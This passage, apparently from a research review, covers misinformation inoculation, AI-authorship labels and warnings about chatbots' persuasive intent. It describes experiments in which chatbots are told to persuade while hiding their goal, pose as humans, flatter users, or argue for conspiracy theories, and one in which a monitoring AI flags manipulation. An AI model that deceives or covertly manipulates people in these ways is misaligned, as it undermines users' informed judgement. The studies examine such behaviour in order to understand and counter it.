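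The objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The classical experiments measured belief after an attack, while the technique studies have mainly measured recognition, reliability ratings and willingness to share. Researchers could run McGuire's design with technique training in place of the rebuttals, which would be more informative than another recognition test.

Another limit is that learning to recognise a manipulation technique helps only if the persuader uses it. An appeal made up of accurate statistics chosen to favour one side may contain no frightening language or false choice. McGuire's students at least had reasons ready to support the belief under attack.

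True claims can also be presented with manipulative techniques. For example, a campaigner can describe climate change, which is a serious threat, in deliberately terrifying terms. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, showed 5,121 people in five European countries true and false statements about climate change, with or without one of seven techniques. All seven also occur in mainstream news. Overall, the techniques made people agree less with the statements, and most of the drop was in agreement with true statements.

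This is probably partly because most Europeans accept the basic facts of climate change, so agreement with true statements had further to fall. The effects also varied by technique. Appeals to authority and false choices increased agreement with false claims relative to true ones, whereas name-calling reduced agreement with both. Bruns and colleagues did not inoculate anyone, but if people already agree less with true claims when they are stated manipulatively, training them to notice the manipulation could reduce their agreement further.

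### Better judgement or more doubt?

The main dispute about technique-based inoculation is now whether it makes people better judges or makes them doubt everything. Researchers cannot tell which has happened if they show people only false headlines. The averages can mislead even when the experiment includes true headlines.

Suppose someone judges ten false headlines and ten true ones. Before training, they call five of the false headlines and two of the true ones false. After training, they call eight of the false headlines and five of the true ones false. They catch three more false headlines but also reject three more true ones, so they still get 13 of the 20 right.

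Signal-detection theory, which researchers first developed for tasks such as reading a radar screen, separates the two changes. Discernment is the ability to tell the items apart, and response bias is the general tendency to give one answer. A common measure of discernment is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of false headlines that a person calls false, F is the share of true headlines that they call false, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Before training, d′ is z(0.5) − z(0.2), or 0 + 0.84. After training it is z(0.8) − z(0.5), or 0.84 + 0. Discernment is exactly the same, and only the bias has moved.

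In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this kind of analysis to five earlier studies of two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, in which players learn manipulation techniques by using them. In earlier reports, players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. In the reanalysis, players became more inclined to call any item false, but no better at telling true items from fake ones when the two were comparable.

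Hoes and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 for other measures against misinformation, including fact-checks and media-literacy advice, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced belief in false claims but also in true ones. They were not inoculation treatments, although general advice on how to spot false news resembles technique training.

How much this matters depends on what people normally read. If a reader's feed contains 95 true items and five false ones, the same shift as in the example would lead them to reject, on average, 1.5 more false items and 28.5 more true ones. The shift could be worthwhile where false items are common.

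Supporters of inoculation have answered with new experiments and larger syntheses. In 2023 Lu and colleagues pooled the literature and found that inoculated people judged misinformation less credible and true information somewhat more credible, the opposite of general doubt. In 2024 Leder and colleagues, a group that included developers of *Bad News*, added practice exercises with feedback on players' answers, which improved discernment. A signal-detection meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues in 2025 addressed the objection directly. Van der Linden, who is one of its authors, writes with other colleagues that it shows inoculation improves discernment of manipulation without making people unduly sceptical of credible content.

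The newer syntheses cover far more than the two games in the 2023 reanalysis, and they make it hard to maintain that inoculation in general only increases doubt. But they do not show that the reanalysis was wrong about those games, or whether people have become better at telling true from false or only at telling manipulative from neutral language. In many experiments, the false items are manipulative and the true items are neutral in tone. A person who has learned to spot loaded language will then sort them correctly without knowing whether they are true, and will do worse when a true claim is made in loaded language.

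In a 2024 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, inoculation made people better at telling true from false content only when combined with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether a claim is correct. This suggests that technique training teaches people to notice techniques, and that they need something else to judge what is true.

### How quickly it fades

Inoculation can help people resist persuasion they meet a month later only if its effects last that long. Maertens and colleagues examined this in 2025 with five experiments and 11,759 American participants. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the *Bad News* game and a video about emotionally manipulative language, and measured the effects immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30 days.

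Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* reports that the treatments' effects lasted for different lengths of time. The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. At 30 days the text's effect had weakened so much that the result was inconclusive, while in the final experiment people who had seen the video were still clearly better than the control group at spotting manipulative content. A 30-second version of the video worked as well as one of nearly two minutes. All the effects declined fastest in the first few days.

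The researchers also tested whether the effects fade because people forget the treatment or because they lose motivation. The second explanation is closer to McGuire's theory, since he expected protection to weaken as people lost the urge to defend themselves. Participants answered factual questions about the treatment and rated how motivated they were to resist misinformation. Memory predicted lasting resistance better than motivation did. Motivation still mattered, partly because motivated people learned more in the first place.

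People who remember more may differ from others in many ways, so this alone does not prove that memory is the cause. The booster treatments test this more directly. Ten days after the original video, some participants saw it again, others saw a video that only repeated how to spot manipulation, and a third group saw one that only renewed the warning about the threat. At 30 days, the video on spotting manipulation had preserved the whole original effect, and the other two had preserved about 86 per cent each.

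The order of these results fits the memory explanation, but the differences are modest, and in one of the five experiments up to 60 per cent of participants had dropped out by day 30. It is less clear whether boosters for the text and the game helped. People who read the text again were still protected at 30 days, but not significantly more than those who had read it once, and a shortened version of the game produced no significant benefit.

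Renewing the warning also did not reliably raise people's stated motivation, but it preserved most of the video's effect, perhaps by reminding them of what they had learned. An occasional reminder may therefore be worthwhile for people who have already learned how a technique works. It cannot be expected to have the same effect on people who have only received a warning, because they have nothing further to remember.

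## Does knowing that a message comes from an AI weaken it?

Unlike an inoculation, an "AI-generated" label takes almost no preparation and can go on a text about any topic. But it contains no counterarguments and no warning that the text is meant to persuade, so it can weaken a message only if people believe the same words less when they think an AI wrote them.

### What a source adds to a message

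People tend to discount a message if they think its source is incompetent or biased. A voter may doubt the crime figures in a candidate's campaign leaflet, even if the figures are correct. But the voter has to notice who produced the leaflet and have that in mind when judging the figures. Source salience, or how noticeable the source is at that moment, might therefore protect people.

An AI label can also make a message more persuasive. If people think of AI as well informed and free of party loyalties, the label gives them a reason to trust the text. The label should therefore reduce persuasion only among people who already think poorly of AI as a source.

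### When the message outlasts its source

Even when people discount a message, the discount may wear off. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen it and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and colleagues called this delayed increase in persuasion the sleeper effect.

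The usual explanation is that people resist the message at first because they distrust its source, and later remember the argument without thinking of where it came from. In experiments in the early 1950s, people could still name the untrustworthy source at the follow-up, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that only the link between source and message had weakened.

The sleeper effect proved hard to reproduce. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues ran a long series of experiments (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988) and found it mostly when people learned about the source after the message. They suggested that the discrediting information acts like a second, opposing message that fades faster than the first.

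*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. Messages from credible sources lost about 0.21 standard deviations of their effect over time, while discredited messages gained 0.08. People who had received no message also moved by 0.08 in the same direction, so on average discredited messages did not really become more persuasive, but they kept more of their effect than messages from credible sources did.

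The message's effect grew over time, by about 0.25 standard deviations, when people had the motivation or knowledge to think about the message and learned only afterwards that they should distrust it. It did not grow when they learned this first. People who expect an unreliable message may pay little attention to its arguments, whereas people who find out later have already taken them in. The increase was also larger when the discrediting information had initially cancelled most of the message's effect, which left more room for recovery.

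The kind of discrediting information may matter too. Persuasion recovered by 0.22 standard deviations when researchers told people the message was false, but by only 0.02 when they attributed it to an untrustworthy source. Timing may explain much of this difference, because people were always told the message was false after they had seen it. When people learned about an untrustworthy source after the message, persuasion recovered by 0.09, which could be chance.

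If these results carry over to AI, a label above a text should not lead to a delayed increase in persuasion. A label at the end is riskier, especially with readers who have thought carefully about the arguments. Readers may also see the same text again without its label. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, gives the example of a friend sending someone an article they had previously seen tagged as "disputed". But a label's effect can only wear off if the label made the text less persuasive in the first place.

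### The same text under three labels

The most direct test comes from Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four American policy proposals, on geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They corrected factual errors but made no other changes. They chose proposals that few people had firm views on, because a label can't reduce persuasion if the message doesn't persuade anyone.

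In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read one of the messages. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. They told one group that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told the third nothing about the author. Among those given the AI label, 94.6 per cent believed it, compared with 89.3 per cent of those given the human label. Of those given no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

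The messages moved attitudes by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The table compares the shift among people who saw the AI label with the shifts in the other two groups.

| AI label compared with | Difference in attitude shift | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| No label | +0.11 points | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| Human label | −1.04 points | −2.89 to +0.80 |

Neither difference was significant. The groups also gave similar ratings of the message's accuracy and were about equally willing to share it.

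Gallegos and colleagues planned the study to detect a difference of 3 points, so they could have missed a smaller one. Still, the interval for the difference when comparing the AI label with no label makes it unlikely that the AI label removed more than about 18 per cent of the average shift. That comparison matters most for labelling laws, because they would leave human-written text unlabelled.

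The comparison with the human label is less conclusive, because its interval includes reductions of up to about 30 per cent. When the researchers left out the 86 people who had not believed their label, the difference grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. Older participants also changed their views less with the AI label than with the human one. People may slightly prefer human experts, even though labelling AI text had no detectable effect compared with leaving it unlabelled.

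### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

The source of a message might matter more in a conversation than in a single text. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They had reason to expect the AI to be more persuasive when it was identified as an AI, because it might seem more impartial than a human and people may find it less embarrassing to admit to a machine that they were wrong.

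Neither the description nor asking the chatbot to write in a more human style made a significant difference. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. Boissin and colleagues also compared a statistical model that included the description and the style with a simpler model that left them out, and the data favoured the simpler one by a factor of more than 500,000. This is strong evidence against the larger model as a whole, but it does not test the description separately, because the larger model also contained several interactions that the data did not support.

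The deception only partly worked. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45 per cent later wrote about the expert as a human and 21 per cent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A later experiment points the other way. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with each participant against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the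 study only during office hours. The chatbot followed the same instructions in both groups.

Compared with people who chatted about an unrelated topic, those with the AI label lost 7.88 points of confidence in their theory, and those with the human label lost 13.76. The effect was 43 per cent smaller when people knew they were talking to an AI. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and more threatening to their freedom.

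The true difference between the labels may be smaller. The researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, who doubted that they had talked to a human, but kept everyone in the AI-label group, however suspicious they were. If the excluded people had changed their minds only as much as the AI-label group did, the gap would shrink from nearly 6 points to about 4. If they had not changed their minds at all, the gap would be less than 2 points.

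Ballot and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. People may care more about the source when their own health is at stake, and public opinion of AI may have become more wary. Both are plausible, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell whether either is right. Neither study included a group that received no information about the source, so they can show what happens when an AI passes for a human, but not how a label would affect someone who is unsure who wrote the message.

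### Labels do affect ratings of accuracy

AI labels have had clearer effects on how accurate people think a text is. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed American and British participants true and false headlines written by journalists or ChatGPT. In the first of two experiments, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points. Labelling a false headline as false lowered them by 9.33 points.

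The AI label reduced ratings of true and false headlines alike, so it did not help people tell them apart. It also reduced ratings of human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the journalists' versions of the same stories. The label lowered accuracy ratings by about the same amount.

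The second experiment suggests that people rated the headlines lower because they took "AI-generated" to mean that no journalist was involved, unless told otherwise. Some participants received an explanation of the term. Among those told that an AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft, the label had no detectable effect. Among those told that an AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no explanation.

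In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found, more worryingly, that an AI label made false posts more credible and correct ones less credible. They asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight short posts about health and food, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were correct and half repeated known rumours. The label, a red notice that the text "was detected as being generated by AI", lowered the ratings of the correct posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

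Lin and Zhang suggest that the label made the false claims seem objective and the correct posts seem to lack human expertise. They add that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in the West. A simpler possibility is that the label just made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had selected correct posts that people in a pilot study found credible and false posts that they found hard to believe, so less confident readers would rate both kinds closer to the middle, producing the same pattern. The study used only four posts of each kind, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that AI labels generally help misinformation.

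### Why a lower rating may not change an attitude

People can rate a text as less accurate and still be persuaded by it, just as they can trust a chatbot less and still accept its argument. One reason is that an AI label has only a small effect on accuracy ratings. Suppose a message shifts people's attitudes by 10 points if they are certain it is accurate, and proportionally less if they have doubts. If a label lowers its perceived accuracy from 70 to 67 per cent, the shift in attitude falls from 7 points to 6.7. An experiment can fairly easily detect a 3-point fall in the rating, but even one as large as that of Gallegos and colleagues would almost certainly miss a 0.3-point fall in the attitude shift.

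The two outcomes can also differ because people think about different things when answering each question. When asked whether a text is accurate, they may consider who wrote it, while a question about a policy may remind them of the arguments. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, describes a study in which people rated the source of some advice as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but thought the advice was just as good and were just as willing to follow it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a similar result.

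This explanation is incomplete, because the AI label in the policy experiment did not reduce accuracy ratings either. One likely reason is that this label called the AI an expert, while the headline labels did not. The policy messages also offered evidence, whereas headlines make claims with little support, so their readers have less to judge besides the label.

### Three explanations for the missing effect

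A label would change nothing if people already knew or assumed that the source was an AI. This may well be true of chatbots, and it could explain why an identity label had almost no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, even though 97.8 per cent of the people who saw it remembered it. Prior knowledge doesn't explain the results for written messages, where the label raised the share of readers who thought an AI was the author from 31 to about 95 per cent. Most of those readers therefore learned from the label that the author was an AI.

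However, people make their own guesses about who wrote a message. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants who read comments labelled as human suspected an AI because the writing was so polished, and some who read comments labelled as AI suspected a human because of typos. Participants ranked comments with no disclosure as their least preferred source, below even those labelled as AI. People may therefore welcome a label for its honesty without becoming more cautious.

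Another possibility is that people don't think AI is a worse source than the alternatives. This fits the policy experiment, where people rated the message as equally accurate under every label. It also fits the headline experiments, where the label stopped mattering once people learned that a journalist had been in charge. The vaccine experiment also supports this explanation, because participants who considered the AI less neutral changed their minds less. But the researchers asked about neutrality after the conversation, so some participants may have called the AI biased because it hadn't convinced them.

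The last explanation is that people are persuaded mostly by the arguments themselves. Boissin and colleagues favour this view, and Gallegos and colleagues suspect that labels have especially little effect on factual, logical messages. A reader can weigh a statistic about college athletes without knowing who wrote it. But a photograph is evidence of an event only if someone was there to take it, so learning that an image is AI-generated removes the reason to believe it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

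Arguments cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the vaccine experiment, the chatbot had the same instructions under both labels, yet people were less persuaded when they knew it was an AI. A better test would combine strong and weak arguments with different labels. If people rely on the arguments, weak ones should persuade less under any label, and the label itself should matter little. If people rely on the source, a trusted label should make weak arguments more persuasive.

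Until someone runs that experiment, the best reading is that people respond mainly to the arguments when they have no particular reason to distrust the AI. The labels in these studies gave no such reason, because they identified the kind of author but not its purpose. The vaccine sceptics seem to have been distrustful already. Other readers might need a more specific reason for suspicion, such as evidence that the AI favours one political side or has instructions to change their minds.

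## Does revealing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduce its influence?

Unlike identity labels, warnings about persuasion removed roughly half of a chatbot's influence in two experiments from 2026. In a third, people who read that ChatGPT might be biased against their political party changed their minds roughly 25% less. But that chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the warning helped people keep them.

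### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Much of this research draws on the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright published in 1994 to explain how consumers deal with advertising and selling. Over their lives, people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to respond. When they notice that someone is trying to influence them, they apply this knowledge, along with what they know about the topic and the persuader. Noticing a tactic changes how people interpret it. For example, a shop assistant's compliment on a jacket seems friendly until the customer remembers that the assistant earns commission.

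In the model, recognising a persuasion attempt does not always lead people to resist it. Counterarguing and reactance are only two of the possible responses. A customer who recognises a sales pitch may still decide that the assistant is honest and buy the jacket.

The model also suggests that a notice will change little if people already know what it reveals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored Facebook posts in which disclosures added little when the intent to persuade was already obvious. A notice could tell chatbot users something new, because many of them use chatbots as neutral helpers and may not expect one to try to persuade them. But a chatbot that argues for one side soon makes its purpose obvious, even without a notice.

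### Showing people the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Each of 1,500 British adults discussed one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had changed many minds in an earlier study, and presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to admit that it was trying to persuade.

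About a third of the participants saw no notice, about a third saw an identity label, and the rest saw the label with an intent warning. Each notice stayed on screen for at least ten seconds before the conversation, and a shorter version remained above and below the chat. The intent warning disclosed the chatbot's position, its instructions, and that it was supposed to hide its goal.

Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position with no notice, 13.1 with the identity label and 6.3 with the intent warning. The equivalence test described earlier ruled out all but small effects of the label on persuasion. Similar tests showed that the label also made little or no difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was. This is probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without a label, 98 per cent said afterwards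 that it had been an AI, and 29.5 per cent mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

The intent warning worked about equally well on both groups of policies, reducing the shift by 7.6 points on the more persuadable ones and 6.2 points on the less persuadable ones. The researchers also estimated a reduction for all 60 policies. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because only about eight people per policy saw the intent warning, and the statistical model pulled each policy's estimate towards the overall average.

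Participants' responses fit the persuasion knowledge model. On seven-point scales, people with the intent warning scored 0.71 points higher than the label group on awareness of persuasion and 0.49 points higher on counterarguing. During the conversation, 15.5 per cent of them objected with a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I disagree", compared with 7.1 per cent of people who saw no notice. Anger stayed low in every group and did not rise significantly. Researchers usually treat anger as a sign of reactance, so this result counts against reactance as the main explanation.

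However, the researchers asked about counterarguing only after measuring people's final attitudes. Someone who has not changed their mind may remember arguing more, so these answers cannot show that counterarguing caused the resistance.

It is also unclear what the warning revealed. People who saw no notice already scored about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness of persuasion, and the intent warning raised this to about 5.2. The warning may have mattered mainly because it told people the chatbot's purpose before its first argument. The mention of concealment may also have mattered, since even people who expect a campaign to argue for its policy may be put off by learning that its chatbot was told to hide this. Everyone in the group saw the full warning, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

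About a fifth of the people who saw the intent warning did not remember it by the end. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the warning reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who remembered it. This estimate assumes the warning had no effect on anyone who forgot it, which may be wrong, because a person can read a warning, become more careful and later forget why.

### A general warning works too

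Orchinik and Rand gave people much less information. They warned in general terms that AI models make mistakes, may show only one side of an issue and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate". They did not mention a topic or position, or say that this particular chatbot had been given such instructions. That makes their warning weaker than an ordinary intent warning, though people could easily infer that the chatbot had been told to persuade or manipulate them.

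In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either factual arguments or emotional appeals. A 100-point measure combined their answers to four questions about housing with their choice of which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation. The warning reduced the chatbot's influence on this measure by 1.8 points (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 2.9).

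In the second study, xAI's Grok 4.5 argued with each of 1,216 participants about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The general warning reduced the shift in participants' views by 3.2 points, although the uncertainty interval just included zero. The reduction was 3.5 points in another group that read the same warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take.

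Naming the side therefore had no detectable added effect, as in the older forewarning experiments. But the second study was too small to rule one out. The difference was 0.3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, so naming the side could have doubled the warning's effect or removed most of it.

Across both studies, the warnings reduced persuasion by an average of 48.1 per cent, with an interval from 36.8 to 59.5. Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation between topics, types of warning or styles of argument, so there was no sign that the warnings worked better against emotional appeals than against factual arguments. However, the separate estimates were imprecise.

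### How half can look like a quarter

The average reduction was only 2.06 points, or about 24 per cent of the shift among people who weren't warned. An invented example with two topics shows how the reduction can be this small even if the warning halves the chatbot's influence every time.

| Topic | Participants | Shift without warning | Shift with warning | Reduction in points | Reduction in per cent |
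|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fees | 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| School uniforms | 100 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 50 |

Both percentages are 50, so their average is 50 however they are weighted. Averaging the reductions in points gives parking fees about ten times as much weight, because the larger sample makes that estimate more precise. The result is (10 × 2 + 6.5) ÷ 11, or about 2.4 points.

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes the true value can vary between topics. The unwarned shifts of 4 and 13 points, however, are so far apart that the analysis treats the topics as really different and gives them nearly equal weight, so the average is about 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30 per cent, although the warning halved the shift on both topics.

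Something similar probably happened in Orchinik and Rand's data. Their housing study had far more people per comparison and a smaller reduction in points. The average shift without a warning was 8.42 points, with an interval from 0.50 to 16.34, so these shifts must have varied a great deal. If the warning removes a similar share of the influence on every topic, 48 per cent is the better estimate of that share. It may be too low, because some of the movement in both groups was drift. But the reduction in points better describes how much public opinion would change, and 2 points on a 100-point scale is small.

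### When the chatbot is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a warning with a chatbot that was trying to correct people. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with mainstream academic economists on at least one of six questions. Some thought that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for citizens. GPT-4.1 then had three exchanges to change each participant's mind, with instructions to be persuasive but not to invent evidence.

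Before the conversation, some Republicans read a warning that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of left-leaning material, and some Democrats read that it contained a lot of right-leaning material. A stronger version of the warning added information about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

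Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent. The share of people who fully reversed their view was 34.4 per cent without a warning and 22.1 per cent with the stronger one, or about 12 fewer in every 100 people.

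Another group read that companies try to make AI balanced but that no system is perfectly neutral. This message had no detectable effect, and the results make a reduction of more than about 17 per cent unlikely. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did not name a side either, but it mentioned persuasion and manipulation and did not reassure people that companies were working on the problem. A reminder that AI is imperfect may not be enough, and people may need to suspect a motive or a slant. However, the two warnings were tested in different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results.

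The transcripts suggest that the partisan warnings made people argue with the chatbot. Participants who read the stronger version wrote more and challenged the chatbot more, but were not clearly more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people look for reasons to defend their political side. If so, the warning should have worked best on strong partisans and people who intensely disliked the other party, but it was not significantly more effective for either group. It also worked whether or not the misconception matched the position of the person's own party. People may simply have become more critical of a source they expected to be slanted.

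A similar drawback may have gone unnoticed in the other experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used automated fact-checking to assess 12,681 claims made by their chatbot, and 95.7 per cent were rated as accurate. The intent warning therefore halved the influence of mostly true information. This was not necessarily a loss, because true facts can mislead people if they are chosen to favour one side. But the warning did not help participants judge whether the chatbot had chosen its facts this way.

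In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. A notice that the chatbot intends to persuade would be true in both cases. If the notice reduced the effect of both kinds of argument by the same proportion, it would help overall only where chatbots mislead people more than they correct them.

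Warnings that respond to what a chatbot does might be more selective. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had a second AI watch conversations and privately alert users to suspected manipulation. This lowered a manipulative chatbot's success rate by 35 percentage points and an honest one's by 8.6.

### An intent warning with little effect

The most recent experiment is less encouraging, as it found no detectable effect of intent warnings. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100 among the 333 people who received no warning, and by 9.1 points among the 132 who were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either.

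To put these results on the same scale as the others, the table divides the difference between the groups by the shift without a warning. The exceptions are the figures that Orchinik and Rand, and DiGiuseppe and Robison, report as percentages. The intervals for the calculated figures are approximate because they ignore the uncertainty in the unwarned shift. A negative number means that the chatbot was more persuasive with a warning.

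| Experiment | Notice before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Identity label | 0% | −20 to 19% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Label, intent and instructions | 54% | 35 to 73% |
| Orchinik and Rand | General or specific warning | 48% | 37 to 59% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI is not perfectly neutral | 2% | −12 to 17% |
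| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI leans towards the other party, milder | 23% | 9 to 35% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI leans towards the other party, stronger | 28% | 16 to 40% |
| Costello and colleagues | AI will try to change your mind | 16% | −23 to 56% |

Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only a reduction of more than half in the chatbot's influence, so their result doesn't contradict the others. It is compatible with no reduction and with one as large as the partisan warnings produced. A much larger reduction is unlikely, because they put the probability that the chatbot kept at least half of its influence at 97 per cent or more.

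If the warning really was weaker, the topic may be one reason. Orchinik and Rand point out that their political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings reduced persuasion on largely factual questions, so the topic can't fully explain the difference.

The warning's wording may matter more. The conspiracy believers were told that the AI would try to change their minds, which gave them no reason to think its evidence was poor. The more effective warnings mentioned manipulation, selective information, concealed instructions or political bias. This chatbot's persuasiveness also came from its evidence. When Costello and colleagues told it to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, people's confidence in their conspiracy theories fell by only 3.8 points. Perhaps an intent warning protects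 people mainly when it makes them doubt the evidence. Using the same chatbot and topic, researchers could test this by giving some people a neutral intent warning and others one that also mentions selective evidence.

### Trust can fall without protecting people

The studies seem to disagree about whether warnings damage trust in AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in generative AI, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning lowered trust in chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations. Chance may explain most of this difference. If trust scores in the first study had a standard deviation of about 25 points, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations would be 2.5 points, just outside the interval that Orchinik and Rand report. It would not be surprising if the partisan warning had a larger effect, since it directly criticised a chatbot that many people use.

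That warning had clearer effects on other outcomes. People rated the chatbot's arguments as less persuasive, were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and became less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not measure general trust in AI, but people who saw their intent warning felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot than the label group did, and were more critical of the campaign behind it and more in favour of penalties.

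A small fall in general trust cannot explain much of the protection. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by an additional 2.1 points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Even people with low trust changed their minds considerably. If trust causes this difference, lowering it by half a point would reduce the chatbot's effect by only about one point.

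Trust can also fall without much change in influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, which flatters and agrees with its users and was instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. A banner warning that it might agree with them "even when you are wrong" lowered trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. But people were still almost as sure they had been in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship.

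The paper's title is more definite than its evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter. The warning reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08, with an interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03, so a useful effect is still possible. The study also had no comparison with a chatbot that did not flatter people, so we can't tell what share of the influence remained after the warning. Still, the result is plausible, because someone warned about a campaigning chatbot can look for flaws in its case, while someone told that they behaved well has little reason to object.

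In *Sensed but Not Told*, a much smaller experiment, 24 people argued with a chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. After they learned that the chatbot could use these signals, they too rated it as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved about as far as before. The researchers always told them halfway through the session, so the lower ratings may reflect tiredness or boredom.

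### Repeated use and false disclosures

The three main experiments on intent and bias tested warnings under favourable conditions. The chatbot argued openly for one position on a topic that people knew in advance. The warning came immediately before a single conversation, and the researchers measured attitudes right after it. Warnings against human persuaders also worked under these conditions.

Real users may see the same warning every day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that its effect may weaken as people get used to it. None of the three experiments repeated the warning or checked whether warned and unwarned people still differed a week later. Participants also had to complete at least two or three exchanges with the chatbot. Outside an experiment, some people would close the chat when they saw the warning, which would protect them from misleading arguments but also deprive them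 of useful ones.

Another untested problem is that a chatbot's operator may lie about its purpose. A campaign could present its chatbot as a neutral adviser, or disclose harmless instructions and use different ones. People who rely on such notices might be less careful than if they had seen none. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a notice saying that companies try to make AI balanced, and it did not make the chatbot detectably more persuasive. However, the notice was not a false promise of neutrality, and it included a reminder that AI has limitations.

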